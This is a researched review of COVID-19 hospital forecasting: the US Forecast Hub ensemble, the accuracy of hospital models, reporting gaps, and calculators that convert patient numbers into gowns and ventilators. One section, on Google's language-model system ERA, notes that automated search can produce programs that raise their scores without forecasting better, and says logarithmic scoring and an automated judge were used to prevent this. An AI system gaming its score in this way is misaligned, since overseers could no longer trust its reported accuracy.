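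*Estimates of regional infectivity of COVID-19 in the United Kingdom* found no such systematic bias in R after the first peak. It did find that the choice of data source changed the estimated size of the peak burden, though with considerable uncertainty. For anyone ordering equipment, differences in the estimated peak matter more than differences in R.

### Removing delays before forecasting

In *Reporting delays*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the delays from published first-wave data without any record of when each report arrived. They studied Italy, Spain, Germany, Denmark, Romania, Turkey, Hubei and its capital Wuhan. They started from a mismatch in the Spanish figures, where reported deaths peaked on 1 April 2020 but the number of people recorded as infectious peaked 22 days later. In the SIRD model, an SIR model with a separate group for deaths, a constant fraction of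 infectious people recover and another constant fraction die each day, so daily recoveries, daily deaths and the number of infectious people should all peak together.

The team attributed the mismatch to reporting delays. They assumed that each reported series is the true series spread out by a delay, with no ascertainment rate, and gave infections, recoveries and deaths separate delay distributions. They then tried ten million random combinations of delay parameters. For each combination, they undid the delays and calculated the correlation between each pair of reconstructed curves. They kept the combination with the largest product of the three correlations. On simulated epidemics with known delays, the method recovered the differences between average delays to within about two days. It cannot recover the delays themselves, because shifting all three curves by a week leaves the correlations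 unchanged.

To measure the benefit of cleaning the data, Ma and colleagues fitted an SIRD model to the raw data and again to the cleaned data, then forecast infections from each fit. They put the delays back into the forecast from the cleaned data before comparing it with later reports. Cleaning cut the forecast error by up to 50%, which is close to the result for Denmark. The forecasts also improved substantially for Spain, but only slightly for Germany and hardly at all for Wuhan and Hubei.

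The researchers attribute the Chinese results to the method's assumption that delays stay the same throughout the wave. Hubei raised its testing capacity from 200 people a day to 2,000 by 27 January 2020, so its delays almost certainly changed. They propose the product of correlations as an early sign of whether cleaning will help. In their main results, however, the product is almost the same for Denmark (0.72), which gained the most from cleaning, and Hubei (0.71), which gained almost nothing.

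The method also probably does not measure reporting delays in the ordinary sense. For Denmark, it estimates that infections took 25 days longer to report than deaths, with a standard deviation of 37 days. Tests were slow in the spring of 2020, but not slow enough to explain that gap. Patients who die of COVID-19 usually do so weeks after infection, and hospitals often record recovery only at discharge, so the curves for infections, deaths and recoveries would peak at different times even if every report arrived instantly. The method probably corrects for some of what the SIRD model leaves out, which may be useful but is not the same as correcting for reporting delays. The 50% improvement is also relative to a model that ignores delays, so a team that already includes them in its observation model, as Sherratt and colleagues did, should expect a smaller one.

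Guglielmi, Iacomini and Viguerie (2023), in *Identification of time delays in COVID-19 data*, included the unknown delay in the transmission equations and estimated it from the second wave in Italy and Austria. They got an average of 11 to 14 days from exposure to identification, which is much more consistent with what doctors observed, and found somewhat different delays for infections, recoveries and deaths. They too kept each delay distribution fixed, although both countries changed their policies several times during the 150-day period.

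## American hospital forecasts tested against admissions, 2020 to 2026

In the spring of 2020, dozens of American teams besides IHME were publishing COVID-19 forecasts, which covered different dates and places and expressed uncertainty in different ways. That April, the CDC and a research lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst began collecting them in a public archive, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. By May 2022 it held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. The archive keeps each forecast as the team submitted it, so researchers can test predictions that were not adjusted after the event.

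### A common format and a combined forecast

Teams could use any method and any data, and submitted their forecasts by Monday afternoon. They forecast weekly cases and deaths up to four weeks ahead and, later, daily hospital admissions up to 28 days ahead. According to *Chimeric forecasting*, each forecast was a set of quantiles, seven for cases and 23 for deaths. A quantile is a number that the outcome should stay at or below with a stated probability, so a team whose 0.9 quantile is 150 admissions gives a 10% chance to more than 150.

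The hub's staff combined the submissions into one forecast, called an ensemble. According to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, they averaged the teams' values at each quantile until 21 July 2020 and took the median from the following week. Suppose five models predict 80, 90, 100, 120 and 400 admissions. The average is 158, well above four of the five forecasts, while the median is 100. But if the fifth team has spotted a new variant and is right, the median discards the only useful forecast.

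Taking medians can also hide disagreement between models. If three models give 95% intervals of 40 to 60, 90 to 110 and 140 to 160 patients, the median lower limit is 90 and the median upper limit is 110. This combined interval is as narrow as each of the three, so a hospital manager who looks only at the combined forecast cannot tell that one team expects about 50 patients and another about 150.

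Combining helps most when models make different mistakes. If n models have errors with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of their average has standard deviation

σ × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ).

If each model's error has standard deviation σ, averaging 12 models with uncorrelated errors reduces it to 0.29σ. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 12 models reduces it only to 0.74σ, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.71σ. Teams that fit their models to the same incomplete hospital reports share the resulting error, even if their equations differ.

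Between December 2020 and July 2021, the hub also excluded admissions forecasts that did not fit the latest data. From February 2021, a model's average prediction for the first seven days had to lie within four standard deviations of the previous week's average. For a state averaging 100 admissions a day with a standard deviation of 10, the allowed range was 60 to 140. CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasts* warned that daily admissions counts varied with staffing and with inconsistent reporting during the week, so a narrow range would have excluded sound models too.

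For deaths and cases, the hub compared forecasts with counts compiled by Johns Hopkins University, which could change after the forecast date. Scoring against revised counts suits planners, who need to know how many patients will come, but a team can score worse because the data it had when it made its forecast were wrong.

### Deaths were easier to forecast than cases

In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) scored the real-time death forecasts that 27 models made from April 2020 to October 2021. A forecast that combined models was the most consistently accurate. About two-thirds of the models beat a naive baseline that assumes coming weeks will look like the last one. Errors 20 weeks ahead were three to five times as large as errors one week ahead.

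A third of the teams would have done better by repeating the previous week's figure. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* (Colonna, Nane and colleagues, 2022) found that most models did worse than a naive baseline. It scored archived death forecasts for 2021 from 22 models and three combined forecasts in 49 states. The scoring method, developed for judging human experts, rewards intervals that are narrow and contain the outcome as often as they should. Many models gave narrow intervals that missed the outcome, and a model with good central forecasts did not necessarily have good intervals. The hub's combined forecast did well on this test too.

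Case forecasts had the more serious weakness of being least accurate when cases were rising or falling quickly. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million live forecasts by 24 teams, made between August 2020 and December 2021 for one to four weeks ahead. Most models beat the baseline overall, and combined forecasts did best. But while cases were growing in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the 95% intervals.

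Much of the difficulty in forecasting comes from the limits of what a forecaster knows when the forecast is made. For example, a state might have 10,000 cases a week, and the number might have been doubling every two weeks.

| | Growth continues | Cases turn and halve every two weeks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week ahead | 14,100 | 7,100 | 2 |
| Four weeks ahead | 40,000 | 2,500 | 16 |

Forecasters cannot tell from past case counts which column will come true. That depends on behaviour, new variants and how many people remain susceptible, and they cannot work out that last number from early counts, as the Wuhan data showed. A four-week interval that reflected this uncertainty would have to stretch from about 2,500 to 40,000, and few teams published one that wide.

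Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because they follow positive tests, by about ten days in England, so forecasters have more than a week's warning when cases start to rise or fall. Cases have no equally good early signal, and changes in testing can make reported cases change direction when infections have not.

Combining forecasts does not solve this. At a turning point most models are still extrapolating the old trend, so they err in the same direction and so does their median. From November 2021 the hub weighted its death forecast towards the ten models with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks, but good scores during 12 weeks of steady growth are weak evidence that a model will forecast the peak correctly.

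The first combined forecast of admissions appeared in the week of 7 December 2020, after admissions had peaked in Illinois and Ohio. The combined admissions forecasts also proved unreliable at longer range. From 27 September 2021, the hub limited its official forecasts to one week ahead for cases and 14 days for admissions, but kept forecasting deaths four weeks ahead. Its staff still produced longer forecasts for research, but said public health officials should not base decisions on them. Hospitals can move nurses or postpone operations within two weeks, but can rarely have equipment manufactured in that time.

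### Eight hospital models in the winter of 2020–21

The hub's evaluations mostly average over all weeks. Hospitals buying supplies care more about when the peak will come and how high it will be. Dautel and colleagues tested forecasts of both for the winter wave of 2020–21. They compared forecasts that teams had published in real time with federal hospital data downloaded in August 2022, long after most corrections.

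The study started with 15 models listed on CDC's website and kept those whose developers had left all past releases public. Nine groups qualified, but two had too few forecasts for the period. The other seven supplied two models of the number of patients in hospital and six of daily admissions, with one of each from IHME. The study covered Arizona, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, New York, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Texas. Each state had more than 5,000 COVID-19 patients in hospital at its peak, and less than half its peak number both before and after.

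The last column of the table gives the average error in the total for the 28 days after each release, where 0.24 means 24% of the true total. The figure after the ± is the standard deviation across states.

| Model | Type | Furthest forecast | Height of the peak | Error in 28-day total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Patients in hospital** | | | | |
| IHME | SEIR with a fitted curve | 130 days | too high on average | 0.24 ± 0.08 |
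| Columbia | SEIR with linked regions | 42 days | too low, later too high | 0.42 ± 0.12 |
| **Daily admissions** | | | | |
| Covid19Sim | SEIR | 130 days | too low, later too high | 0.29 ± 0.12 |
| Johns Hopkins (JHU IDD) | SEIR with linked regions | 41 days | too low | 0.35 ± 0.17 |
| Karlen | difference equations | 30 days | generally no peak | 0.39 ± 0.15 |
| Georgia Tech (GT-DeepCOVID) | deep learning | 30 days | generally no peak | 0.49 ± 0.11 |
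| UCLA (five states) | modified SEIR | 100 days | too low | 0.52 ± 0.14 |
| IHME | SEIR with a fitted curve | 103 days | too low | 0.59 ± 0.09 |

Early releases typically predicted the peak two to four weeks too early or too late. Their predictions of its height were typically off by about 50%, more often too low than too high. A hospital that trusted such a forecast could have ordered half of what it needed and expected the rush in the wrong month. In the spring of 2020, by contrast, New York had prepared for several times as many patients as it received.

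The choice of states exaggerates the tendency to forecast too low. Dautel and colleagues picked waves that had turned out large, and selecting the largest outcomes favors cases that forecasters underestimated. The test left out states where models predicted a big wave that never came. The tendency may still be real, since several models forecast too low in nearly every state, but its general strength can't be measured from this sample.

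The error in a predicted peak date can also shrink without the forecast improving. Before the real peak, almost every release from UCLA showed admissions falling from the first day. Such a model places the peak on the day of release, so it is 40 days early when released 40 days before the real peak and ten days early when released ten days before it. Columbia's error moved in a nearly straight line from too early to too late. A model that always puts the peak 30 days ahead would produce the same pattern, being 30 days early when released 60 days before the peak and 20 days late when released ten days before it.

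The two models that generally predicted no peak, Karlen and Georgia Tech, forecast only 30 days ahead, so their October releases could not have shown a peak in January. Missing the peak counts against them only in the last month before it, when their forecasts mostly kept rising. For someone ordering a month of gowns, the total matters more than whether the forecast shows a peak, and Karlen had a smaller error in the 28-day total than UCLA or IHME's admissions model, both of which predicted peaks.

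Every model produced quantiles or intervals, but Dautel and colleagues scored only the median forecasts, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Their results therefore don't show whether a hospital that prepared for, say, the 90th percentile would have been safe. A median that is 50% too low does little harm if the upper limit is realistic and the buyer orders supplies based on it.

### Model type or calibration

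Model type explains little of the difference. The first and last models in the table were both built on SEIR equations, and both came from the same institute. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* reached a similar result for influenza with far more data. Statistical models did better than transmission models and machine learning when teams forecast doctor visits for flu-like illness, but no type was consistently better in the recent seasons, when teams forecast hospital admissions. CDC's combined flu forecast ranked near the top.

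Dautel and colleagues suggest that calibration explains part of the variation in accuracy. Covid19Sim had the smallest error among the admissions models, and its developers refitted it every week to reported cases and deaths. IHME also updated its model often, which might explain why it forecast patient numbers better than Columbia did.

This is plausible, but the study did not test it. IHME's admissions model was updated just as often and had the largest error. Covid19Sim's lead is also small compared with the variation between states. Its average error was 0.06 lower than the Johns Hopkins model's, and with eight states the standard error of that difference is about 0.07. Columbia's result depends partly on the researchers' choice of the version that assumed no reduction in contacts. If people met less as hospitals filled up, that version was bound to end too high, however well Columbia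 had fitted it to past data.

IHME's two results suggest that the error lay in the conversion from infections to hospital care, where the New York bed forecasts had also gone wrong. Both models share the same transmission equations, yet one was fairly accurate and the other fell far short in every state. When numbers are steady, patients in hospital equal daily admissions multiplied by the average length of stay. If forecast admissions were 59% too low while the number of patients was about right, the model's average stay may have been about 2.4 times too long (1/0.41). Alternatively, IHME may have scaled its patient numbers directly to hospital reports and left admissions unscaled.

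Separating the effects of calibration and model structure would require running one model with several calibration methods, and several models with one method, all on the same version of the data. Until then, it is safest to assume that a model's label does not indicate its accuracy, and that forecasts of patients and forecasts of admissions need separate checks even when they come from one team.

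### When the counts stopped

The hub lost most of its targets in 2023. It stopped accepting case forecasts in the week of 20 February and death forecasts in the week of 6 March. Johns Hopkins ended its data collection on 10 March. When the federal public health emergency expired that May, many states ended their own reporting, according to Nordot.

Forecasts of hospital admissions continued because federal rules still required hospitals to report them. That requirement lapsed on 1 May 2024, and the hub stopped accepting submissions the same day. *COVID-19 hospitalizations hit record low, the CDC says* (Benadjaoud, 2024) reported 5,615 admissions in the latest week, the lowest on record, compared with more than 150,000 at the Omicron peak. CDC's *Previous COVID-19 Forecasts* (2024) announced that the forecasts would pause until the autumn.

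Mandatory reporting resumed in the week of 3 November 2024, according to Kansas Hospital Association's *Hospital Respiratory Data Reporting Requirement Begins Next Week* (2024). It was now weekly and also covered influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). The six-month gap still affects calibration, because a model that estimates the seasonal pattern of COVID-19 from past years has no reliable national count for the summer of 2024. CDC's seasonal model used inferred hospitalisation rates from April to October 2024, according to the agency's *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*, so it was fitted partly to the assumptions behind those rates.

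CDC now runs the hub itself. Teams submit forecasts of weekly admissions for the country, the 50 states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico by 11 p.m. on Wednesdays. CDC's *COVID-19 Forecast Hub* lists five target weeks: the week that has just ended, the current week and the three after it. Hospitals' preliminary figures come out on the day of the deadline and the official ones two days later, so teams work from data that are about to be revised and have to nowcast admissions for the week that has just ended.

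The combined forecast is still the median of all eligible submissions. CDC's *Behind the Model* explains that the hub focuses on admissions because hospitals report them widely, deaths are rarer, and managers can respond to a surge by adding staff or delaying operations. It says planners used such forecasts during the pandemic when buying consumables and equipment, but gives no example of a forecast changing an order.

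Since June 2025 teams have also been able to forecast the share of emergency department visits due to COVID-19. Many hospitals report these visits automatically, which keeps the data fairly stable. Admissions tend to follow the visits by one to two weeks, so the visits give forecasters some early warning of admissions, though less than case counts once gave of deaths.

The newest admissions figures are incomplete. CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026), updated on 16 October, listed 31 states where fewer than 80% of hospitals had sent complete data for the latest week, and the national share was also below 80%. Hospitals had so far reported 3,800 admissions for the week ending 10 October. The combined forecast for two weeks later was 3,600, with a 95% interval of 2,500 to 5,800, which CDC described as a decrease.

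If the missing hospitals resemble the others and report later, the 3,800 will rise to at least 4,750. A count of 3,600 two weeks later would then be a fall of 24%, rather than the 5% in the published figures. It is at least as likely that some models treated 3,800 as nearly final and that the forecast is too low. If the missing hospitals never report, the trend may be right, but every figure will be lower than the true number of patients. Anyone ordering supplies from the forecast has to decide which of these is happening.

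Fewer teams take part than during the pandemic. Twelve groups contributed 13 admissions forecasts that week. The CDC warns that individual models can be more accurate than the combined forecast, especially when the combined forecast draws on few models. It also warns that the combined forecast may not reliably predict rapid changes.

### Forecasting programs written by a language model

The hub's archive also suits automated competition because it has a fixed format and a single score. In September 2025 Google released a preprint on Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), a system that writes scientific software and improves it by trial and error. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2026) used ERA to write programs that forecast COVID-19 admissions.

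ERA gives a language model a description of the task, the data and the scoring rule. The language model writes a program, which ERA runs and scores. ERA then picks one of the programs written so far, favouring those that score high or have rarely been revised, and has the language model rewrite it. For the COVID-19 task, each search covered 2,000 programs. The team repeated the search for every forecasting period of the 2024–25 season, chose the program with the best weighted interval score over the preceding six weeks, and used it to forecast the following weeks. The search changed the equations as well as the parameters, unlike ordinary calibration.

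Aygün and colleagues ran this test on past data after the season had ended. Across 52 states and territories and four target weeks, Google's forecasts had an average weighted interval score of 25.9, which was 11% better than the 29.1 for the hub's combined forecast (lower is better). But Google's programs used the data as they stood on 1 May 2025, while the hub's teams had only what hospitals had reported by each deadline. Aygün and colleagues mentioned that they had ignored this difference.

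Late reports can make a forecasting method look much more accurate in a retrospective test than it was in real time. Suppose a state's hospitals admit 200 people in Christmas week and another 200 the week after, but have reported only 120 of the Christmas admissions by the forecast deadline. A team that assumes the next week will match the latest count forecasts 120, which is 80 too low. If the same method is run the following May, it starts from the full count of 200 and its forecast is exactly right.

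Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, obtained Google's forecasts and checked how much of the advantage came from such cases. They sorted the forecasts by how much the latest count available on the day later changed, and divided Google's average score by the hub's in each group:

| Later change in the latest count | Share of forecasts | Google's score divided by the hub's |
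|---|---|---|
| up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| more than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

Where the data had barely changed, the two performed equally well. The nine largest revisions, out of 1,430 combinations of state and week, accounted for 20% of Google's total advantage. A single forecast date, 28 December 2024, accounted for 28%, and reports are especially unreliable over the holidays. Bracher and Funk concluded that almost all of the gain came from information the live teams did not have.

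The pattern is strong evidence but not quite proof. Large revisions may be most common in weeks that are hard to forecast for other reasons, and ERA's programs might have handled those weeks better even with the original data. The groups with revisions of up to 10% still show a combined gain of 6%, but small revisions leak information too. When Bracher and Funk instead grouped the forecasts by the number of admissions added or removed, the gain for revisions of up to ten admissions was only 2%. Rerunning the whole search on the data available each week would settle the question. Until then, the fair conclusion is that the programs roughly matched the hub in 2024–25 rather than improving on it by 11%. Matching it is still impressive for software written by a language model.

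Aygün and colleagues also reported 14 forecasting strategies that beat the hub's combined forecast. Some came from instructing ERA to merge two existing models, such as one based on transmission and one based on recent trends. The comparison used only three forecast dates, 5, 12 and 19 April 2025, which together cover six different weeks. The 14 came from several dozen strategies, and in so short a test some would probably have come out ahead by luck. The strategies also had the advantage of later data.

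Google then submitted forecasts to CDC's hubs every week during the 2025–26 season, before anyone knew the outcome and with the same incomplete data as other teams. In *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) reported that a combination of ERA's programs consistently matched or outperformed CDC's combined forecasts for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV. Google Research (2026) reported that the forecasts ranked at or near the top of the public leaderboards for influenza and COVID-19. RSV had no public leaderboard, so Google Research relied on its own analysis.

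Bracher and Funk accept the live result and see no conflict with their criticism. Google had changed its method from picking one program to combining many, and a model's rank can shift considerably from one season to the next. Nicholas Reich, who runs the leaderboards, is a consultant to the project and one of the study's researchers. The forecasts were public before the outcomes, so his involvement gives little reason to doubt the result.

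The live study also addressed a risk of automated search, that a program can raise its score without forecasting better. In tests on past data, Martinson and colleagues found that measuring errors on a logarithmic scale prevented this. They also used an automated judge to check that programs meant to follow an epidemiological theory did so.

Forecasts that do well over a season can still be poor at a turning point. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) noted that flu forecasts had again become less accurate when admissions changed rapidly. ERA's speed may be its most useful feature for hospitals. A search takes hours or days, while a team of modellers might need months, so ERA could provide forecasts for a region or a new disease that no team has time to model.

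None of these forecasts extends more than three weeks past the current week. The ventilators that the federal government ordered from General Motors in April 2020 were due nearly five months later. CDC publishes a seasonal outlook for decisions that far ahead, and its record is mixed. In August 2024 CDC assumed that a variant able to evade immunity would emerge by November, but none had by December. In August 2025 it expected the combined peak of COVID-19, influenza and RSV admissions to be within 20% of the previous winter's. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* found that the combined peak was within the expected range, although the individual diseases did not behave as experts had expected. A hospital can use the same bed for a patient with any of the three diseases, so the combined figure was the relevant one for beds.

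## From patients to gowns and ventilators: demand calculators compared

To work out how many gowns to order, a hospital needs a demand calculator as well as a forecast of COVID-19 admissions. The calculator converts numbers of patients into quantities of equipment. Dautel and colleagues, who found that hospital forecasts typically missed the height of the winter peak by about 50%, also tested these calculators. As far as they know, they were the first to do so.

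### Contacts, staff and reuse

A calculator starts with the number of patients at each level of severity, because staff visit a patient in intensive care more often than one on an ordinary ward. It then works out how many items staff use on each group. Code for Philly, a group of volunteer programmers, documents a calculator from the University of Pennsylvania that does this in two ways. For items that staff change between contacts with patients,

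items per day = patients × contacts per patient per day / contacts per item.

For items that staff keep for a shift or longer,

items per day = staff per shift × shifts per day / shifts per item.

Suppose a hospital has 100 COVID-19 patients and each has 20 contacts with nurses a day. If nurses put on a new mask for every contact, they use 2,000 masks a day. If each nurse looks after four patients, works one of two daily shifts and wears one mask per shift, they use 50 a day. If they wear each mask for five shifts, they use ten. The Pennsylvania calculator has standard, contingency and crisis settings for such rules, and choosing the wrong one can distort the estimate of supplies needed more than a bad epidemic forecast would.

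Ireland's health watchdog, HIQA, found 13 models of demand for protective equipment. The table draws on its review, *Identification of demand models for estimating the quantities of personal protective equipment* (2021), which describes the models without judging their quality.

| Calculator | What the user enters | Source of the quantity per patient |
|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization (WHO) | cases in a country | staff per bed, and experts' rules on use |
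| Johns Hopkins | cases, admissions or deaths | 20 gown changes per inpatient per day, from some counts of actual use and clinicians' judgement |
| University of Pennsylvania | patients by level of care, new admissions | discussions with clinicians at one hospital |
| Ontario | cases in a region | observed daily contacts, multiplied by the items each contact requires |
| Ulm, Germany | patients and length of stay | the hospital's own recorded use in April 2020 |
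| CDC burn rate calculator | stock and deliveries | none needed, since it measures use directly |

The calculators also cover different people. The WHO's includes cleaners, ambulance crews and laboratory staff. The Pennsylvania one leaves out cleaners, outpatients and everyone in hospital for reasons other than COVID-19, so a buyer has to add their needs separately.

### CHIME

The Pennsylvania calculator takes its patient numbers from CHIME, the COVID-19 Hospital Impact Model for Epidemics. Penn Medicine, the university's hospital system in Philadelphia, released it in mid-March 2020. CHIME is an SIR model for hospital managers, who know how many COVID-19 patients they have but not how many people in the region are infected. It works backwards:

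infections = current inpatients / (market share × hospitalisation rate).

Market share is the proportion of a region's patients who come to a given hospital or group of hospitals. *Locally Informed Simulation to Predict Hospital Capacity Needs During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Weissman, Crane-Droesch and colleagues, April 2020) gives a worked example in which three hospitals together had 13 inpatients and a 15% share, and 2.5% of infected people needed a bed. That gives 13 / (0.15 × 0.025), or about 3,470 infections in the region, when it had confirmed 157.

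CHIME then turns an assumed doubling time into a transmission rate. If infections double every six days, they grow by 12.2% a day. Each day 1/14 of infected people, or 7.1%, recover, so new infections must add 19.4% a day, and R0 is 0.194 × 14 = 2.7. Halving social contact would halve the 19.4% and lengthen the doubling time to 27.5 days.

In its launch announcement, Penn Medicine (2020) called the doubling time the most influential input and said it had ranged from 3 to 13 days in other countries. The table starts from two inpatients, the number Penn's downtown hospitals had on 14 March, and assumes steady growth.

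| Doubling time | Patients after 7 days | Patients after 30 days | Growth over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 10 | 2,048 | 1,024-fold |
| 4 days | 7 | 362 | 181-fold |
| 6 days | 4 | 64 | 32-fold |
| 13 days | 3 | 10 | 5-fold |

Penn's analysts tried to calibrate the doubling time to their first week of patients. In a post of 24 March, Penn Medicine (2020) reported that six days fitted slightly better than four, although its clinicians believed the true doubling time was shorter than six. The analysts wisely kept both as scenarios, because the two predictions differ by only two or three patients after a week, about as much as chance variation in such small numbers.

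The analysts had less reason to be confident in the hospitalisation rate, which they cut from 5% to 2.5% in the same exercise. Their spreadsheet divided known infections by an assumed detection rate of 10%, then multiplied by the market share and the hospitalisation rate. Keeping the hospitalisation rate at 5% and doubling the detection rate to 20% would have fitted equally well. They chose the lower hospitalisation rate because of news of studies suggesting that up to half of infections were mild or asymptomatic. As with Wuhan's ascertainment rate, the choice hardly affects the forecast for the next week but roughly halves or doubles the forecast peak.

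Weissman and colleagues ran the model 1,000 times for each doubling time, drawing the other inputs from plausible ranges:

| Doubling time | Hospital beds at the peak (95% interval) | Intensive care beds | Ventilators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 12,650 (5,072 to 25,348) | 1,608 (386 to 3,596) | 599 (161 to 2,130) |
| 6 days | 4,467 (1,738 to 8,966) | 487 (116 to 1,106) | 170 (45 to 632) |
| 10 days | 3,131 (908 to 4,707) | 338 (60 to 576) | 118 (23 to 327) |
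| Existing capacity | 1,045 | 253 | 183 |

The peaks differ much less than the numbers would after a month of unchecked growth, because every epidemic in the model eventually runs short of susceptible people. The ventilator forecast is the least certain, since each step from infection to ventilator adds another uncertain input. At a six-day doubling time, the upper limit is five times the lower limit for beds and 14 times for ventilators. The team assumed that 5% to 26% of inpatients would need intensive care, and that 30% to 90% of those would need a ventilator.

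Managers could still use the results to plan for beds, since the central forecast was at least three times capacity at every doubling time. They cancelled operations and persuaded the state to exempt a new hospital building from its ban on construction, to get 119 beds early. The ventilator forecast was much less useful, because at a doubling time of six days it put the chance of running out at 50%.

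Ochsner Health, a hospital group in New Orleans, built a simpler version of CHIME. In *Locally Informed Modeling to Predict Hospital and Intensive Care Unit Capacity*, Fort, Seoane and colleagues (2020) explain that they calibrated it to the number of patients in intensive care because test results came too slowly to use cases. They started the model with ten infected people and shifted its curve along the calendar until it matched this number. They then drew curves for several other values of R0 and watched which one the hospitals' patient numbers followed. They report that the model accurately predicted the early April peak of 250 patients in intensive care and 487 on ordinary wards.

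With several curves on the chart, one was likely to end up close to the counts. The counts also followed different curves. At first, the intensive care count followed the curve for an R0 of about 2, while ventilator use ran between the curves for 2 and 3. Both groups of patients came from the same epidemic, so at least one of the assumed shares or lengths of stay must have been wrong. Doctors had also been putting patients on ventilators early, partly to protect staff from droplets. Once they turned to CPAP and similar devices, as in England, the need for ventilators fell well below what the original ratio implied.

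### Calculators given the right patient numbers

Dautel and colleagues gave the calculators recorded cases, deaths or hospital data instead of epidemic forecasts. Any error or disagreement would then come from the calculators or from how the researchers had adapted them.

The three ventilator models tested all multiply the number of intensive care patients by a fixed ratio. Two set it at about 0.54, and CHIME's default settings imply 0.66, though Weissman and colleagues used 0.46 in their paper. In state data from April 2020 to March 2021, the average ratio moved between roughly 0.4 and 0.75. In some states the ratio passed 1, because patients outside intensive care were also on ventilators. The assumed values are therefore reasonable averages, but a state with 1,000 intensive care patients that planned on 0.54 would have prepared 540 ventilators. Even if its ratio matched the average, it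 would have had between about 400 and 750 patients on ventilators, depending on the date.

The gown comparison covered the United States from October 2020 to February 2021. Estimates from the WHO tool, which starts from cases, peaked near 7 million gowns a week. Estimates from the Johns Hopkins tool, which starts from deaths, peaked near 3 billion a week, or about 70,000 a day for every hospital in the country. Dautel and colleagues called the Johns Hopkins estimate excessive and attributed the gap largely to the different starting points.

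The figure of 3 billion gowns is probably a mistake. As the researchers describe it, the Johns Hopkins tool sets intensive care admissions at 14% of deaths and hospital admissions at four times that, or 0.56 per death. About 23,000 Americans died in the worst week of January 2021, so the tool would have given about 13,000 hospital admissions. At 20 gowns a day for an assumed stay of ten days, those patients would need 2.6 million gowns, about a thousandth of the published figure. If the 14% instead means that deaths are 14% of intensive care admissions, the total is about 130 million gowns, still far below 3 billion. The study's abstract also reports five-fold differences between gown models. And when the researchers compared four calculators, Pennsylvania's gave the highest figures for most of the period, which could not have happened if the Johns Hopkins figure were right.

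Estimating demand from deaths is risky in any case. The two readings of the 14% imply 0.56 or 29 hospital admissions per death. IHME's ratio had settled at about four by the summer of 2020, so the first reading would give about seven times too few admissions and the second about seven times too many.

Of the four calculators compared, the one from Children's National Hospital in Washington gave the lowest figures when set to let each worker reuse a gown with the same patient. Nobody can say which calculator was most accurate, because there are no public data on how many gowns American hospitals used. One charity recorded requests for donated equipment, but hospitals got most of their supplies elsewhere. Dautel and colleagues found ten calculators that predicted demand for gowns but had to drop six, either for lack of data or because they could not see how the tools worked.

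Test kit shipments provide a rough check on the WHO tool, which can assume that a country tests everyone with suspected COVID-19, or only severe and critical cases plus a tenth of the milder ones. From April 2020 to September 2022, American manufacturers' shipments mostly fell between the two predictions. This is mild support for the tool, because the two predictions are far apart. The shipment data also left out 20–25% of the laboratory tests on the market and all rapid antigen tests, which the tool counts. In January 2022 the predictions rose sharply but shipments did not, perhaps because people were using tests they already had.

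### One forecast, three calculators

Kamar, Maalouf and colleagues (2021), researchers in Beirut, compared three calculators in *Challenge of forecasting demand of medical resources and supplies during a pandemic*. They used CHIME to project infections in Lebanon for 200 days from 14 May 2020, under four levels of social distancing, then entered the same projections into CHIME's equipment calculator, the WHO tool and a calculator from their own hospital. The table shows the scenario in which people cut their contacts by 30%.

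| | CHIME | Beirut hospital | WHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatient beds at the peak | 4,016 | 4,896 | 2,665 |
| Intensive care beds at the peak | 912 | 1,224 | 2,665 |
| Ventilators at the peak | 602 | 1,224 | 266 |
| Ventilators per intensive care patient | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Gowns per day, as published | 1,610,456 | 45,709 | 535,175 |

Lebanon had 687 ventilators available for COVID-19 patients. The Beirut calculator showed that it needed 537 more, while the other two showed no shortage. Most of this difference comes from how the calculators define which patients need intensive care and ventilators. The Beirut calculator assumes that everyone in intensive care needs a ventilator. The WHO tool assigns all severe and critical patients to intensive care but assigns ventilators only to the critical ones.

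With no distancing, CHIME projected a peak of 113,356 inpatients, while the WHO tool projected 11,876. Lebanon has 11,794 ordinary hospital beds, so the WHO tool may have limited the number of patients to roughly the beds available. If so, its output describes what hospitals could use at that capacity and can't show how many more beds the country needs.

CHIME's gown figures are hard to believe. Its 1.6 million a day in the 30% scenario comes to 400 for every inpatient at the peak, and its 51 million a day without distancing is more than seven for every resident of Lebanon. Perhaps the study printed 200-day totals as daily averages. Dividing by 200 gives about 8,000 gowns a day in the 30% scenario, which would make CHIME's estimate the lowest of the three instead of the highest. The WHO tool's glove figures look wrong too, since they fall from 211 million a day with distancing to 45 million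 without it, even though the epidemic is worse.

When the number of inpatients falls, gown use falls by a smaller proportion. Under the strictest distancing, the Beirut calculator projected at most 71 inpatients but a need for 11,811 gowns a day, because staff who test people need them too. A buyer who multiplied a quiet month's gown order by the growth in admissions would therefore order far too many.

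Kamar and colleagues recommend using more than one calculator. Doing so exposes disagreements, but averaging the three ventilator figures would be pointless because they count different patients. The study also had no records of actual use to compare the figures with. It extended CHIME's projections to 200 days, although Code for Philly's *Model Parameters* caps them at 30 because the model should be used to predict only a few weeks ahead.

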